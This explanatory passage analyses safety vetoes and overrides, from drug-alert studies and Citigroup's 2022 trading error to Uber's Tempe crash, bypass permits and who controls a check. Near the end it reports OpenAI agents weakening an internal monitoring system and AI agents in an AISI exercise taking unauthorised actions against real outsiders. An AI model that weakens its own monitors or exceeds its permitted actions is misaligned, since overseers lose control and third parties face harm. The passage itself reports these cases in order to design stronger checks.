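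Research on drug-interaction alerts has found similar results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covers 24,849 alerts in primary care, from a system whose designers had already removed many unimportant warnings. Doctors still overrode 60% of them. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate, which implies that doctors overrode at least 32% of correct alerts. The sample came from the 62 doctors and other prescribers with the highest override rates, so it may not represent the rest. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not yet been peer-reviewed, pooled earlier studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the pooled rate is almost useless for predicting what would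 happen in a particular hospital.

Overrides are common enough to undo much of a veto's benefit. It is less certain that false alerts cause people to override correct ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes the usual explanation, often called alert fatigue, in which overriding becomes a habit and doctors overlook alerts that could prevent harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a narrative review, cites a study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. That study was cross-sectional and relied partly on the nurses' own reports. Wards with more alerts may also have sicker patients or busier staff.

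Some overrides look more like judgement than habit. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examines warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Doctors overrode 845 of the 1,412 alerts (60%) for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but 37 of the 949 alerts (4%) for patients who had not. Fatigue alone can't explain this difference. The doctors may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again. That is often sensible, but it can be wrong if the dose or the patient's health has changed.

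The hospital's assumed rise from 10% to 30% is therefore plausible but unproven. A hospital could test it by running the two settings on comparable wards and measuring how often staff overrode correct vetoes under each setting.

### What reduces overrides

The same painkiller study suggests that alerts work better when they depend on facts about the individual patient. Doctors overrode 37% of its alerts overall, a low rate for this kind of research. But the study had no comparison group with ordinary alerts, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the genetic information.

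The strength of the alert also seems to matter. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports results for three levels of alert at a specialist hospital:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The hospital used different alert levels for different problems, so the table doesn't show what would happen if it made every reminder mandatory. Doctors may have changed more prescriptions after mandatory alerts partly because those alerts covered more serious errors. The reminders are still hard to defend, because they produced more than 52,000 messages and stopped 517 prescriptions.

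A hospital can also remove bad rules. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all labelled severe, and found that the medical content of 112 was wrong or lacked good evidence. Four kinds of alert accounted for 83 of the 112, including one that warned about dangerous potassium levels when the product contained hardly any potassium. Correcting the few rules behind them would have removed about three-quarters of the mistaken alerts without changing any threshold.

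Other alerts are medically correct but arrive at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that prompts doctors to verify the list of medicines a new patient takes at home. It fires when a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished preparing it, so the doctor has little choice but to dismiss the alert.

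Fewer overrides don't guarantee fewer injuries, though. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, reviewed seven randomised trials and one other controlled study, with a total of 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but the review found no significant reduction in the harmful interactions the alerts targeted. The odds ratio was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.34, so the true effect could be a large reduction or an increase. This is the best evidence available on whether such alerts help patients, and it gives builders no reason to assume that they do.

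A veto that is well tuned for one site may also be badly tuned for another. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) reports that reviewers found 86.4% of a system's alerts clinically useful at one hospital but only 26.5% at a second, even though 99.7% of the alerts at the second were technically correct. A new site should measure how many of the veto's blocks are useful there before it relies on a threshold set elsewhere.

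### An HIV triage system with two vetoes

A system can avoid some of these problems by referring uncertain cases to a person and deciding the rest automatically. In *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*, Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026) tested two vetoes on a model that reads hospital notes and decides whether they suggest possible HIV infection. They used whether a doctor had ordered an HIV test as the correct answer, leaving out routine requests, so the model predicts a doctor's suspicion rather than infection. The test set contained 1,373 patients, 218 of them suspected cases.

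The conformal veto is designed to detect ambiguous notes. It keeps the set of answers that are plausible at a chosen risk tolerance, $\alpha$. With a tolerance of 5%, this set should include the correct answer at least 95% of the time, as long as new patients resemble those used for calibration. The case passes if exactly one answer remains and goes to a doctor if both or neither remain.

The distance veto flags unusual patients. The model turns each patient's notes into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space, and the researchers grouped the points for each answer into clusters. The veto measures how far a new patient's point is from the nearest cluster for the predicted answer, and refers the patient to a doctor if that distance is greater than for 99% of the correctly classified patients used for calibration. Some of the referred patients had notes dominated by psychiatric terms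 that had barely affected earlier predictions.

The system gives an automatic answer only if both vetoes allow it:

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \hat{y}, & |\Gamma^{\alpha}(x)| = 1 \text{ and } d(x,\hat{y}) \le \tau_{\hat{y}} \\ \text{refer}, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer for patient $x$, $\Gamma^{\alpha}(x)$ is the set of plausible answers, $d$ is the distance and $\tau_{\hat{y}}$ is the distance limit for that answer.

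The table shows results for the researchers' main model, with ten trained versions combined. The last column is the F2 score on the automatic decisions. F2 combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, because missing a suspected case is worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

| Risk tolerance | Patients decided automatically | Suspected cases referred | F2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
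| 1% | 67.7% | 33.2% | 0.982 |
| 2% | 77.4% | 24.8% | 0.969 |
| 5% | 91.3% | 10.2% | 0.913 |

The score improves partly because the system hands its hardest cases to doctors. Without any referrals, it was 0.821.

At the 5% tolerance, Morales-Sánchez and colleagues report 62 false alarms among the automatic decisions. Combined with their other figures, this implies that the system wrongly cleared about 7 suspected cases. At 1%, it wrongly cleared at most about 3. Lowering the tolerance from 5% to 1% sent about 320 more patients to doctors, while the system wrongly cleared roughly 4 to 7 fewer suspected cases and raised about 50 to 60 fewer false alarms. The study didn't measure whether the doctors would have judged the referred patients correctly.

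Tightening the tolerance only from 2% to 1% is harder to justify. It added about 130 referrals to the doctors' work, but the confidence intervals for the two F2 scores overlap, so the improvement in safety isn't established. The intervals for the main model and the researchers' alternative model at the same tolerance also overlap.

The researchers then removed one veto at a time, at the 5% tolerance:

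| Vetoes in use | Patients decided automatically | F2 score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 91.3% | 0.913 (0.888–0.935) |
| Conformal only | 92.6% | 0.902 (0.875–0.926) |
| Distance only | 98.8% | 0.831 (0.785–0.872) |

Removing the conformal veto clearly made the automatic decisions worse. Removing the distance veto changed the score by only 0.011, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Morales-Sánchez and colleagues call both vetoes essential, but they base their claim of a statistically significant gain on a comparison with a standard uncertainty threshold, which scored 0.824. That comparison doesn't show that the distance veto adds anything to the conformal one.

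The researchers also calculated an overall score that penalises referrals as well as mistakes. The score was 0.788 with the distance veto alone and 0.755 with both vetoes, but the researchers acknowledge that the intervals for these scores overlap too.

The distance veto may still be useful. On its own it referred about 16 patients, and adding it to the conformal veto increased referrals by about 18, so the two vetoes evidently referred almost entirely different patients. A designer wants this from a second check, but 18 patients are too few to show whether it catches real mistakes. A larger test could compare the two designs patient by patient, which is more sensitive than comparing separate intervals. It should also use fresh data, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers chose the distance limit on calibration data or on the test set.

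### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A trading error at Citigroup's London broker-dealer in May 2022 shows how hard and soft vetoes can work on the same mistaken decision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened. A person rather than an AI proposed the trade, but the vetoes served the same purpose as they would in an AI pipeline.

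On 2 May, a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order system created 349 orders worth $444 billion in total.

The trader checked one field before continuing. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by their price, but the price data was missing, so the software used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total.

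The order system then displayed 711 warnings in one window, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of them came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. The hard blocks stopped any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The soft blocks, which the trader could override, included limits of:

- $100 million for the whole basket
- $50 million for a single order
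- 30% of a share's average daily trading volume for a single order

The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. This dismissed every soft warning at once, but the hard blocks still canceled 58 orders. A final window then showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
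| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading system rejected the seven orders because of missing data and market holidays, not because it detected the mistake. The last two rows add up to $187.6 billion, $1.4 billion less than the algorithm received. That difference matches the value of the shares the algorithm sold before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order.

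The firm sold about 24 times as much as the trader intended and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the sale starting. The damage was limited because the algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the day, which left time to cancel most of it.

The hard blocks stopped 56% of the basket by value, but they checked each order separately. The London desk had no hard limit on the basket as a whole, although the firm's New York desk had used one since 2013. The New York limit, $4 billion in 2022, would have cancelled the entire basket. The FCA also found that a hard limit based on trading volume, which the firm already used for orders sent to the market by another route, would have stopped all the orders.

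Missing market data also weakened two checks at once. It put the misleading number on the trader's screen and kept the soft warning about the whole basket from showing its value. The warning showed only a message that the system couldn't find the value, and the trader would have had to scroll to the end of the list to see that message. The dosing contract avoids this kind of failure by never allowing an order that lacks a required value.

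Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. The firm had raised the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and then didn't review it for more than two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended just eight orders. The firm returned the limit to 5% four days later. It also added a $4 billion hard limit for baskets and reduced the hard limit for single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

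This incident shows that a correct number on a confirmation screen may not stop someone who believes the order is right. We can't tell from one incident how often traders overrode these warnings or whether they had become used to doing so.

### Choosing a hard or a soft veto

Making a soft veto hard prevents staff from releasing hazardous proposals, but it also prevents them from correcting false vetoes. Let $\pi$ be the share of a rule's blocks that are correct, $r$ the share of correct blocks that staff override and $s$ the share of false blocks that they override. A hard veto does less harm overall if

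$$\frac{H}{C} > \frac{(1-\pi)s}{\pi r}$$

where $C$ is now the cost of leaving a safe dose blocked. At the hospital's first setting, with the same assumed override rates of 10% for correct blocks and 90% for false ones, the right-hand side is about 15. A hard veto on everything would therefore be better only if a hazardous dose did more than 15 times as much harm as withholding a safe one.

Applying the formula to each rule makes more sense. If 95% of a rule's blocks are correct, the ratio falls to about 0.5, so the hospital should make the rule a hard veto even if withholding a safe dose is somewhat worse than giving a hazardous one. A limit that catches tenfold overdoses in children might qualify. If only 10% of the blocks are correct, the ratio rises to 81, and a soft veto or a better rule is usually the right choice.

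Poly and colleagues recommend choosing by category instead, with hard stops for drug interactions, kidney warnings and warnings about older patients, and soft stops for allergies. Based on their own data, these categories seem too broad. Reviewers judged between 0% and 95% of interaction overrides appropriate, depending on the study, so a hard stop on all interactions could block a lot of good treatment. Conversely, a recorded life-threatening reaction to the exact drug ordered may warrant a hard stop even if most allergy alerts don't.

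A rule can also have two limits. Citigroup's soft limit for a basket was $100 million, and its later hard limit was $4 billion. The wide gap lets traders place unusually large orders after a warning, while the hard limit blocks orders that are almost certainly mistakes. The hospital could similarly set a soft limit at the top of a drug's normal range and a hard limit well above any dose used in practice.

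### Recording, reviewing and limiting overrides

An override should release one exact order, for a limited time, and leave enough information for someone to judge it later. The hospital can add this record to the dosing contract:

```
OVERRIDE RECORD
  veto_response    request digest, version and reason code
  overridden_by    named person, never the specialist model
  justification    choice from a short list, plus free text
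  follow_up        required test or check, with a due date
  valid_until      time when the override expires
  outcome          added later from the patient's record
```

The follow-up field addresses a weakness in existing systems. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding an alert, but Poly and colleagues found no confirmation that the doctors did the monitoring. If a doctor chooses that reason, the ordering software should schedule the blood test and alert someone if it isn't done.

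Reviewers need to look at both overrides and accepted vetoes to work out how often staff override correct vetoes. At the hospital's first setting, pharmacists would have 474 vetoes to check. They should judge each dose without knowing whether staff released it, then calculate the override rate separately for correct and false vetoes. They should also group the results by rule, so that one bad rule doesn't make the whole veto module look unreliable.

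A high override rate should prompt someone to examine the rule, but the software shouldn't weaken it automatically. Some proposed systems learn each doctor's responses and stop showing alerts that the doctor usually dismisses. Such a system could learn to hide correct alerts from the doctors who most often ignore them. Training it on reviewers' judgements instead would reduce this risk.

The software should also make overrides harder to give carelessly:

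- Each soft veto needs its own decision, with no button that dismisses a whole list.
- Related warnings should appear as one message with the most serious problem first.
- For the most dangerous drugs, a second qualified person should approve the override.
- Someone who overrides far more correct vetoes than colleagues do should have those cases reviewed.

A fixed quota on overrides would be a mistake, because a doctor who had used it up might have to withhold a safe and urgent treatment. The second approval takes time, so the hospital should reserve it for rules whose blocks are usually correct.

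Changes to the threshold need similar controls. Each change should have a named owner, a reason and an expiry date, after which the old value returns unless someone renews the change. At Citigroup, a three-month expiry would have forced a decision about the 15% limit in June 2020, almost two years before the mistaken trade.

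## Controlling who can switch the veto off

An override releases one blocked dose, but switching the veto off for a ward, a weekend or a class of drugs releases every hazardous dose in that group without warning anyone. The harm depends on how many hazardous doses come through while the veto is off.

Let $h$ be the share of hazardous proposals that arrive while the veto is off, and $m$, as before, the veto's miss rate. Every hazard in the first group passes, and so does a share $m$ of the rest, so the total share that passes is

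$$h + (1-h)m$$

For the hospital's 200 hazardous doses, this gives:

| Hazards arriving while the veto is off | Passed, with a 10% miss rate | Passed, with a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 2 |
| 5% | 29 | 12 |
| 15% | 47 | 32 |

Switching off the better veto causes a larger proportional increase in missed hazards. If 5% of hazardous doses arrive while the veto is off, the number that pass rises by 45% with the weaker veto but becomes six times as large with the better one. At 15%, the better veto lets through more hazardous doses than the weaker one would if it were never switched off. The two let through equal numbers at about 9%.

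Improving the rules doesn't reduce the number of hazardous doses that pass while the veto is off. Even a perfect veto would pass 10 of the 200 hazardous doses if it were off for 5% of them. The miss rate a supplier advertises is $m$, which only covers the time the veto is on, so a buyer should also ask how often and when customers switch the product off.

### Off periods are often dangerous ones

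Hours of downtime can be a poor guide to $h$. Suppose the veto is off for a share $t$ of the year, and hazards arrive $k$ times as fast during that time as they do otherwise. Then

$$h = \frac{kt}{kt + 1 - t}$$

If the veto is off for 2% of the year, about a week, and hazards arrive at a constant rate, $h$ is 2% and about 24 hazardous doses pass. If hazards arrive five times as fast while the veto is off, $h$ rises to about 9% and 37 hazardous doses pass.

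Maintenance is one of several reasons to expect $k$ to be above 1. A hospital might switch the veto off while it moves patient records to a new database, which is when errors in weights and units are most likely. Chemical plants have a similar problem at start-up, when readings such as a low flow are normal but would trip the protection. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override*, a trade article, notes that overrides for start-up need more care in risk analysis than those for repairing or testing a device.

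Engineers also often remove a check during testing to see what a new component does without it, when they know least about that component. Time pressure is another reason people ask for the veto to be off, and the ward most likely to ask is the one with too many very sick patients and too few staff. Citigroup likewise loosened its limit on price movements when markets were volatile.

An attacker who knows the maintenance schedule can choose when to act, and then $k$ has no useful upper limit.

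### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

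The car was a Volvo XC90, modified by Uber, that Volvo had fitted with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. The braking system could stop the car when commands from Uber's software were leading to a collision, though it did not screen proposed commands as a veto module would. It also had much of the independence a good veto needs, since a different company had built it and it used its own radar and camera.

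Volvo's systems, including emergency braking, switched off automatically whenever Uber's software took control and came back on when a person drove. The companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread signals from the other. They also said that the car's brake module had no way to decide which command to follow if both systems told it to brake. Emergency braking therefore protected people from a human driver's mistakes but was off for every mile that the experimental software drove, so $h$ was 100% for hazards in autonomous mode.

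Uber's software first detected the woman when she was 350 feet (107 metres) away. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) and could have stopped in roughly a quarter of that distance.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
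| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds that steering will no longer work, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Begins a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph.

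The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her previous locations, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object.

Uber deliberately added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. If a collision was still coming after the pause and the permitted braking couldn't prevent it, the software would only slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

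Removing the pause alone would probably have achieved little. Uber capped how hard the software could brake, and also let the braking build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Over 1.2 seconds, that would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph, so it would still have hit the pedestrian at around 35 mph. Braking at 8 metres per second squared from the same moment, after a delay of a tenth of a second, would have reduced the impact speed to around 15 mph. These rough calculations from the NTSB's figures suggest that Uber had replaced Volvo's automatic braking with a much weaker system.

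Uber relied on the operator to compensate. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

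Uber had reason to doubt that operators would stay attentive. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, even though it usually reviewed cabin video only after someone reported a problem. A few months before the crash, it also cut the crew from two people to one. The software, Volvo's brakes and a second person could each have been a safeguard, but by March 2018 safety depended almost entirely on one person watching a car that usually drove itself without trouble.

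Volvo simulated what its own systems would have done, varying the woman's walking speed and angle across 20 runs. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 runs, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The simulations assumed perfect sensors and a steady walk in a straight line, and Volvo was testing its own product. The car was also travelling at the edge of the system's range, since its pedestrian detection worked only up to 43 mph. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided some independent support by recreating the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. If the braking system had been left on, it would probably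 have made the crash less severe, and quite possibly would have prevented it.

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, with Volvo's warning and braking systems switched on. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. Both of the original reasons for disabling the check were therefore solvable integration problems. Uber also:

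- removed the one-second pause and let the software brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash
- quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up
- kept an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed for people crossing anywhere
- put two people in each car and added a camera system that warns a driver who looks away

At first it ran the cars only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. It reported no rise in false alarms after removing the pause, but a car at that speed doesn't have to brake nearly as hard as one at 45 mph, so the fear behind the pause may still have been justified on faster roads.

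A hospital could repeat Uber's decision without noticing. If its old dose checker keeps sending duplicate alerts during a trial of a new specialist model, the hospital might switch the checker off until the trial ends. That would stop the duplicates but leave the new model, the least proven part of the system, unchecked.

### Four questions about control

Uber's car had a separate check, but starting Uber's software was enough to turn that check off. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a way to find such arrangements in advance. They group everything under the same effective control into a "trust domain". Two servers with the same administrator belong to one trust domain, even if they stand in different buildings. A check adds no real separation from a trust domain that can do any of four things to it:

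- alter its rule
- supply every input it accepts
- disable it
- route around it

For the dosing veto, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Who might be able to do it | A control |
|---|---|---|
| Who can alter the rule? | Pharmacists who edit dose limits, the veto's supplier, anyone who can change the list of approved versions | Two people sign each change |
| Who can supply every input? | The specialist model, if it may fill in clinical values, or whoever runs the server that passes on weights and test results | Values come from the chart, with some taken from a second source |
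| Who can disable it? | Server administrators, or any software account that can change the veto's settings | The specialist model and its supplier have no such account |
| Who can route around it? | A doctor who phones in an order, the nightly renewal job, anyone who can write directly to the pharmacy's database | The pharmacy accepts only orders with a valid "allow" |

As the first row shows, the list of approved versions needs as much protection as the rules, because anyone who can add a version to it can get past the version check in `execute`.

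If the ordering software fails closed, it holds every order when an administrator stops the veto, because it receives no verdict. To release orders unchecked, the administrator would also have to change the ordering software. But if that software has a setting such as `veto_required = false`, whoever controls the setting can disable the check without touching the veto.

The specialist model itself might also disable the check. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had weakened parts of an internal system that monitors for misbehaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. A builder should therefore assume that a model may use any permission it has to edit its own checks, and should not grant that permission.

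Wu and colleagues turn the questions into a calculation. For each route by which an action can happen, they list the trust domains whose cooperation the route needs. Calling this list $\text{Req}(w)$ for route $w$, a group of domains $X$ can make the action happen if

$$\text{Req}(w) \subseteq X \quad \text{for at least one feasible route } w$$

The smallest such groups are the most concerning. Suppose three domains matter in the hospital. The supplier controls the specialist model, the pharmacy controls the veto's rules and the IT department controls the ordering software. The pharmacy and the supplier could together release a dose that the current rules would block, if the pharmacy loosened the rule and the model proposed the dose. The IT department could release it alone by entering the order and editing `execute` to skip the veto. The smallest group therefore has one member, so the veto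 offers no protection against a careless or compromised IT department.

Now suppose the ordering software runs a new version of `execute` only if the pharmacy has signed it. The smallest groups that can release the dose are then IT with the pharmacy and the supplier with the pharmacy.

That holds only if IT can't issue itself a new pharmacy signing key. Such emergency powers are easy to forget, and the paper's most useful instruction is to include recovery, update and maintenance routes in the list. In the paper's protocol, the ordinary route requires five trust domains, but replacing a certificate reduces the number to three.

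Wu and colleagues also treat control over the evidence of an action as a separate power from control over the action. If the IT department can both disable the veto and edit the log, it can remove the evidence that the veto was off. The hospital should send the log to a system that neither the IT administrators nor the specialist model can alter.

The paper is an unreviewed preprint by employees of a security company, Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, and its main case study is the company's own protocol. It provides no evidence that people who use the framework find more weaknesses than people who don't. The authors acknowledge that the framework can't reveal a route nobody has thought to list. They also leave open whether anyone can bypass the protocol's protections once it is in use. The four questions are still a good checklist, partly because people can use them without the formalism.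 Asking the third question about Uber's car would have exposed the problem in a few minutes.

### Testing models with their safeguards off

Disabling a check is sometimes justified. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tests what models can do without some of their usual safeguards, because a check that blocks dangerous behaviour also hides whether the model is capable of it.

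AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. AISI ran it 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers deliberately switched off. These classifiers are separate filters that block dangerous uses of a model. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action aimed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

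The exercise can't show that the classifiers would have prevented these actions, because AISI describes no comparison runs with the classifiers on. Other conditions could also have contributed. The agents had open internet access, nobody had told them not to use it against outsiders, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the intended limits.

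The counts also show that disabling the classifiers was not enough to produce the behaviour, since it did not occur in 112 of the runs. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, which implies that the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's. The behaviour therefore occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The classifiers were off for both models, so something else must explain the difference. These percentages are shaky, though, because AISI says that the 19 actions formed a few connected patterns of behaviour rather than separate incidents.

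A proper test would repeat the exercise on a simulated internet, with the classifiers on in half of the runs and everything else unchanged. It would also have to record what the classifiers blocked, because classifiers that refused the whole exercise at the first step would prevent every later action without showing whether they could recognise an attack on an outsider during permitted work.

The incident is more informative about what should replace a check while it is off. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity after it had begun, and the team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But AISI had no dedicated monitoring to watch this evaluation and block actions as they happened. It admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, less capable models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. It now plans to add live monitoring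 and to require a justification each time an evaluation needs internet access.

### Bypass permits

Process plants have long had to manage the same problem, because engineers often cannot repair or test an active safety device without shutting down the plant. The process-industry standard, IEC 61511, therefore allows bypasses only under certain conditions. Instrumentation Tools quotes the main clauses.

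Someone must authorise every bypass, and the plant must log each bypass's status. A key lock or password should prevent unauthorised use. The plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it, and how long it may last.

A bypass should also disable as little as possible. It stops a sensor's signal from triggering a shutdown, but the signal still reaches the operators, the alarms still sound and the manual shutdown button still works. Similarly, the hospital can have its ordering software temporarily stop enforcing the veto's verdicts while the veto keeps producing and recording them. Afterwards, pharmacists can see which doses it would have blocked and check those patients first.

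The standard requires a maximum time for each bypass. In a podcast, Kenexis, a safety consultancy that also sells software for managing bypasses, says this limit should come from the repair and test times engineers assume when they estimate how likely a safety function is to fail when the plant needs it. A bypass that lasts longer makes the estimate wrong. The assumed repair time is often 72 hours, which the presenter traces to the idea that if a device fails on a Friday evening, the day shift can fix it on Monday.

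The hospital can calculate its own limit from the off-time formula. If it can accept a total share $T$ of hazardous doses getting through, then

$$h_{\max} = \frac{T - m}{1 - m}$$

If a hospital tolerates 24 of the 200 hazardous doses (12%) getting through, and the veto misses 10% of hazards when it is on, no more than 2.2% of hazards may arrive while it is off. If hazards arrive at a steady rate, the veto can be off for about eight days a year. If they arrive five times as fast during off periods ($k = 5$), the limit falls to about 40 hours. A hospital that doesn't know $k$ should use the shorter limit.

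These figures assume that nothing replaces the veto. If a substitute check misses a share $s$ of the hazards that arrive during the off period, the total share that passes is

$$hs + (1-h)m$$

If 15% of hazards arrive while the veto is off, a pharmacist who misses one hazardous dose in five would reduce the number that pass from 47 to 23. An overloaded pharmacist who misses three in five would reduce it only to 35.

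Kenexis recommends using a second device that does the same job, if there is one. If the substitute is a person, the instructions must specify what to watch, when to act and what to do, and plant staff must check that a person could realistically respond in time. Uber's arrangement fails this test. Its software sounded an alert only a fifth of a second before impact, so the operator could be an effective substitute only if she noticed the danger without it. In the hospital, the limit is more likely to be workload. If each check takes three minutes, one pharmacist can handle 20 doses an hour, and a ward that orders 60 an hour needs two more pharmacists or a narrower bypass.

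A permit for the dosing system might look like this:

```
BYPASS PERMIT
  scope         kidney-limit rule, dialysis ward only
  reason        laboratory has changed its reporting units
  requested_by  ward pharmacist
  approved_by   head of medication safety
  period        Tuesday 09:00 to 17:00
  substitute    second pharmacist checks each affected dose
                before release
  stays_on      all other rules, recording of verdicts,
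                pump limits
  at_expiry     rule returns; affected orders wait until
                someone corrects the rule or signs a new permit
```

A permit's scope matters most for reducing $h$. Switching off one rule on one ward exposes far fewer patients than switching off the whole veto, so the software should make the narrow bypass easier to request. The approver should not be someone whose work the veto is delaying. Neither the specialist model nor its supplier should be able to request or approve a permit.

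The last line goes further than the quoted clauses of IEC 61511, which require a written procedure for clearing a bypass but not automatic restoration. The software that Kenexis describes sends reminders when a bypass is overdue. Having a person end the bypass makes sense in a plant, where restoring a sensor that a technician has taken apart could cause an unnecessary shutdown. Software can usually return to its earlier settings without that risk, and a forgotten bypass is a much more likely problem than a harmful restoration.

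If the laboratory's units are still wrong when the rule is automatically restored at 17:00, it will produce bad verdicts, so the permit makes affected orders wait. Staff will want to avoid this delay by repeatedly extending the bypass. Each extension should require a new risk assessment, and after two or three the hospital should treat the bypass as a permanent change to the veto and repeat its safety tests.

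### Who must hold the switch under the law

Some US brokers let customers send orders to an exchange through the broker's own connection. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to have automated checks that stop certain orders before they reach the market. Customers may prefer weaker checks, because the checks slow their orders down and sometimes block them. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The broker must also allow only authorised people to access the trading technology, a requirement repeated in SEC staff guidance.

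A broker may use another company's software for the checks, but according to the National Law Review, it must keep exclusive control of the software and investigate how it works rather than simply trust the supplier. A broker may also hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a broker, but only if that customer is better placed to carry them out and isn't trading for its own account. The last condition is sensible because it keeps control away from a firm that would profit from letting its own orders through.

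In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, criticises firms that relied on suppliers' tools without understanding them or let a trading venue set financial limits on its own. FINRA also expects firms to document why they change a credit or capital limit and to make sure that temporary changes revert to the earlier values. The second requirement resembles the automatic restoration in the hospital's permit.

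The rule covers only brokers, but the hospital could adopt its main requirement by stating in the dosing contract that only the hospital may change the veto's rules, thresholds or operating state. The veto's supplier could still propose an update, which would take effect after the hospital had tested and signed it. Urgent faults would take longer to correct, so the hospital would need someone able to approve an update at any hour.

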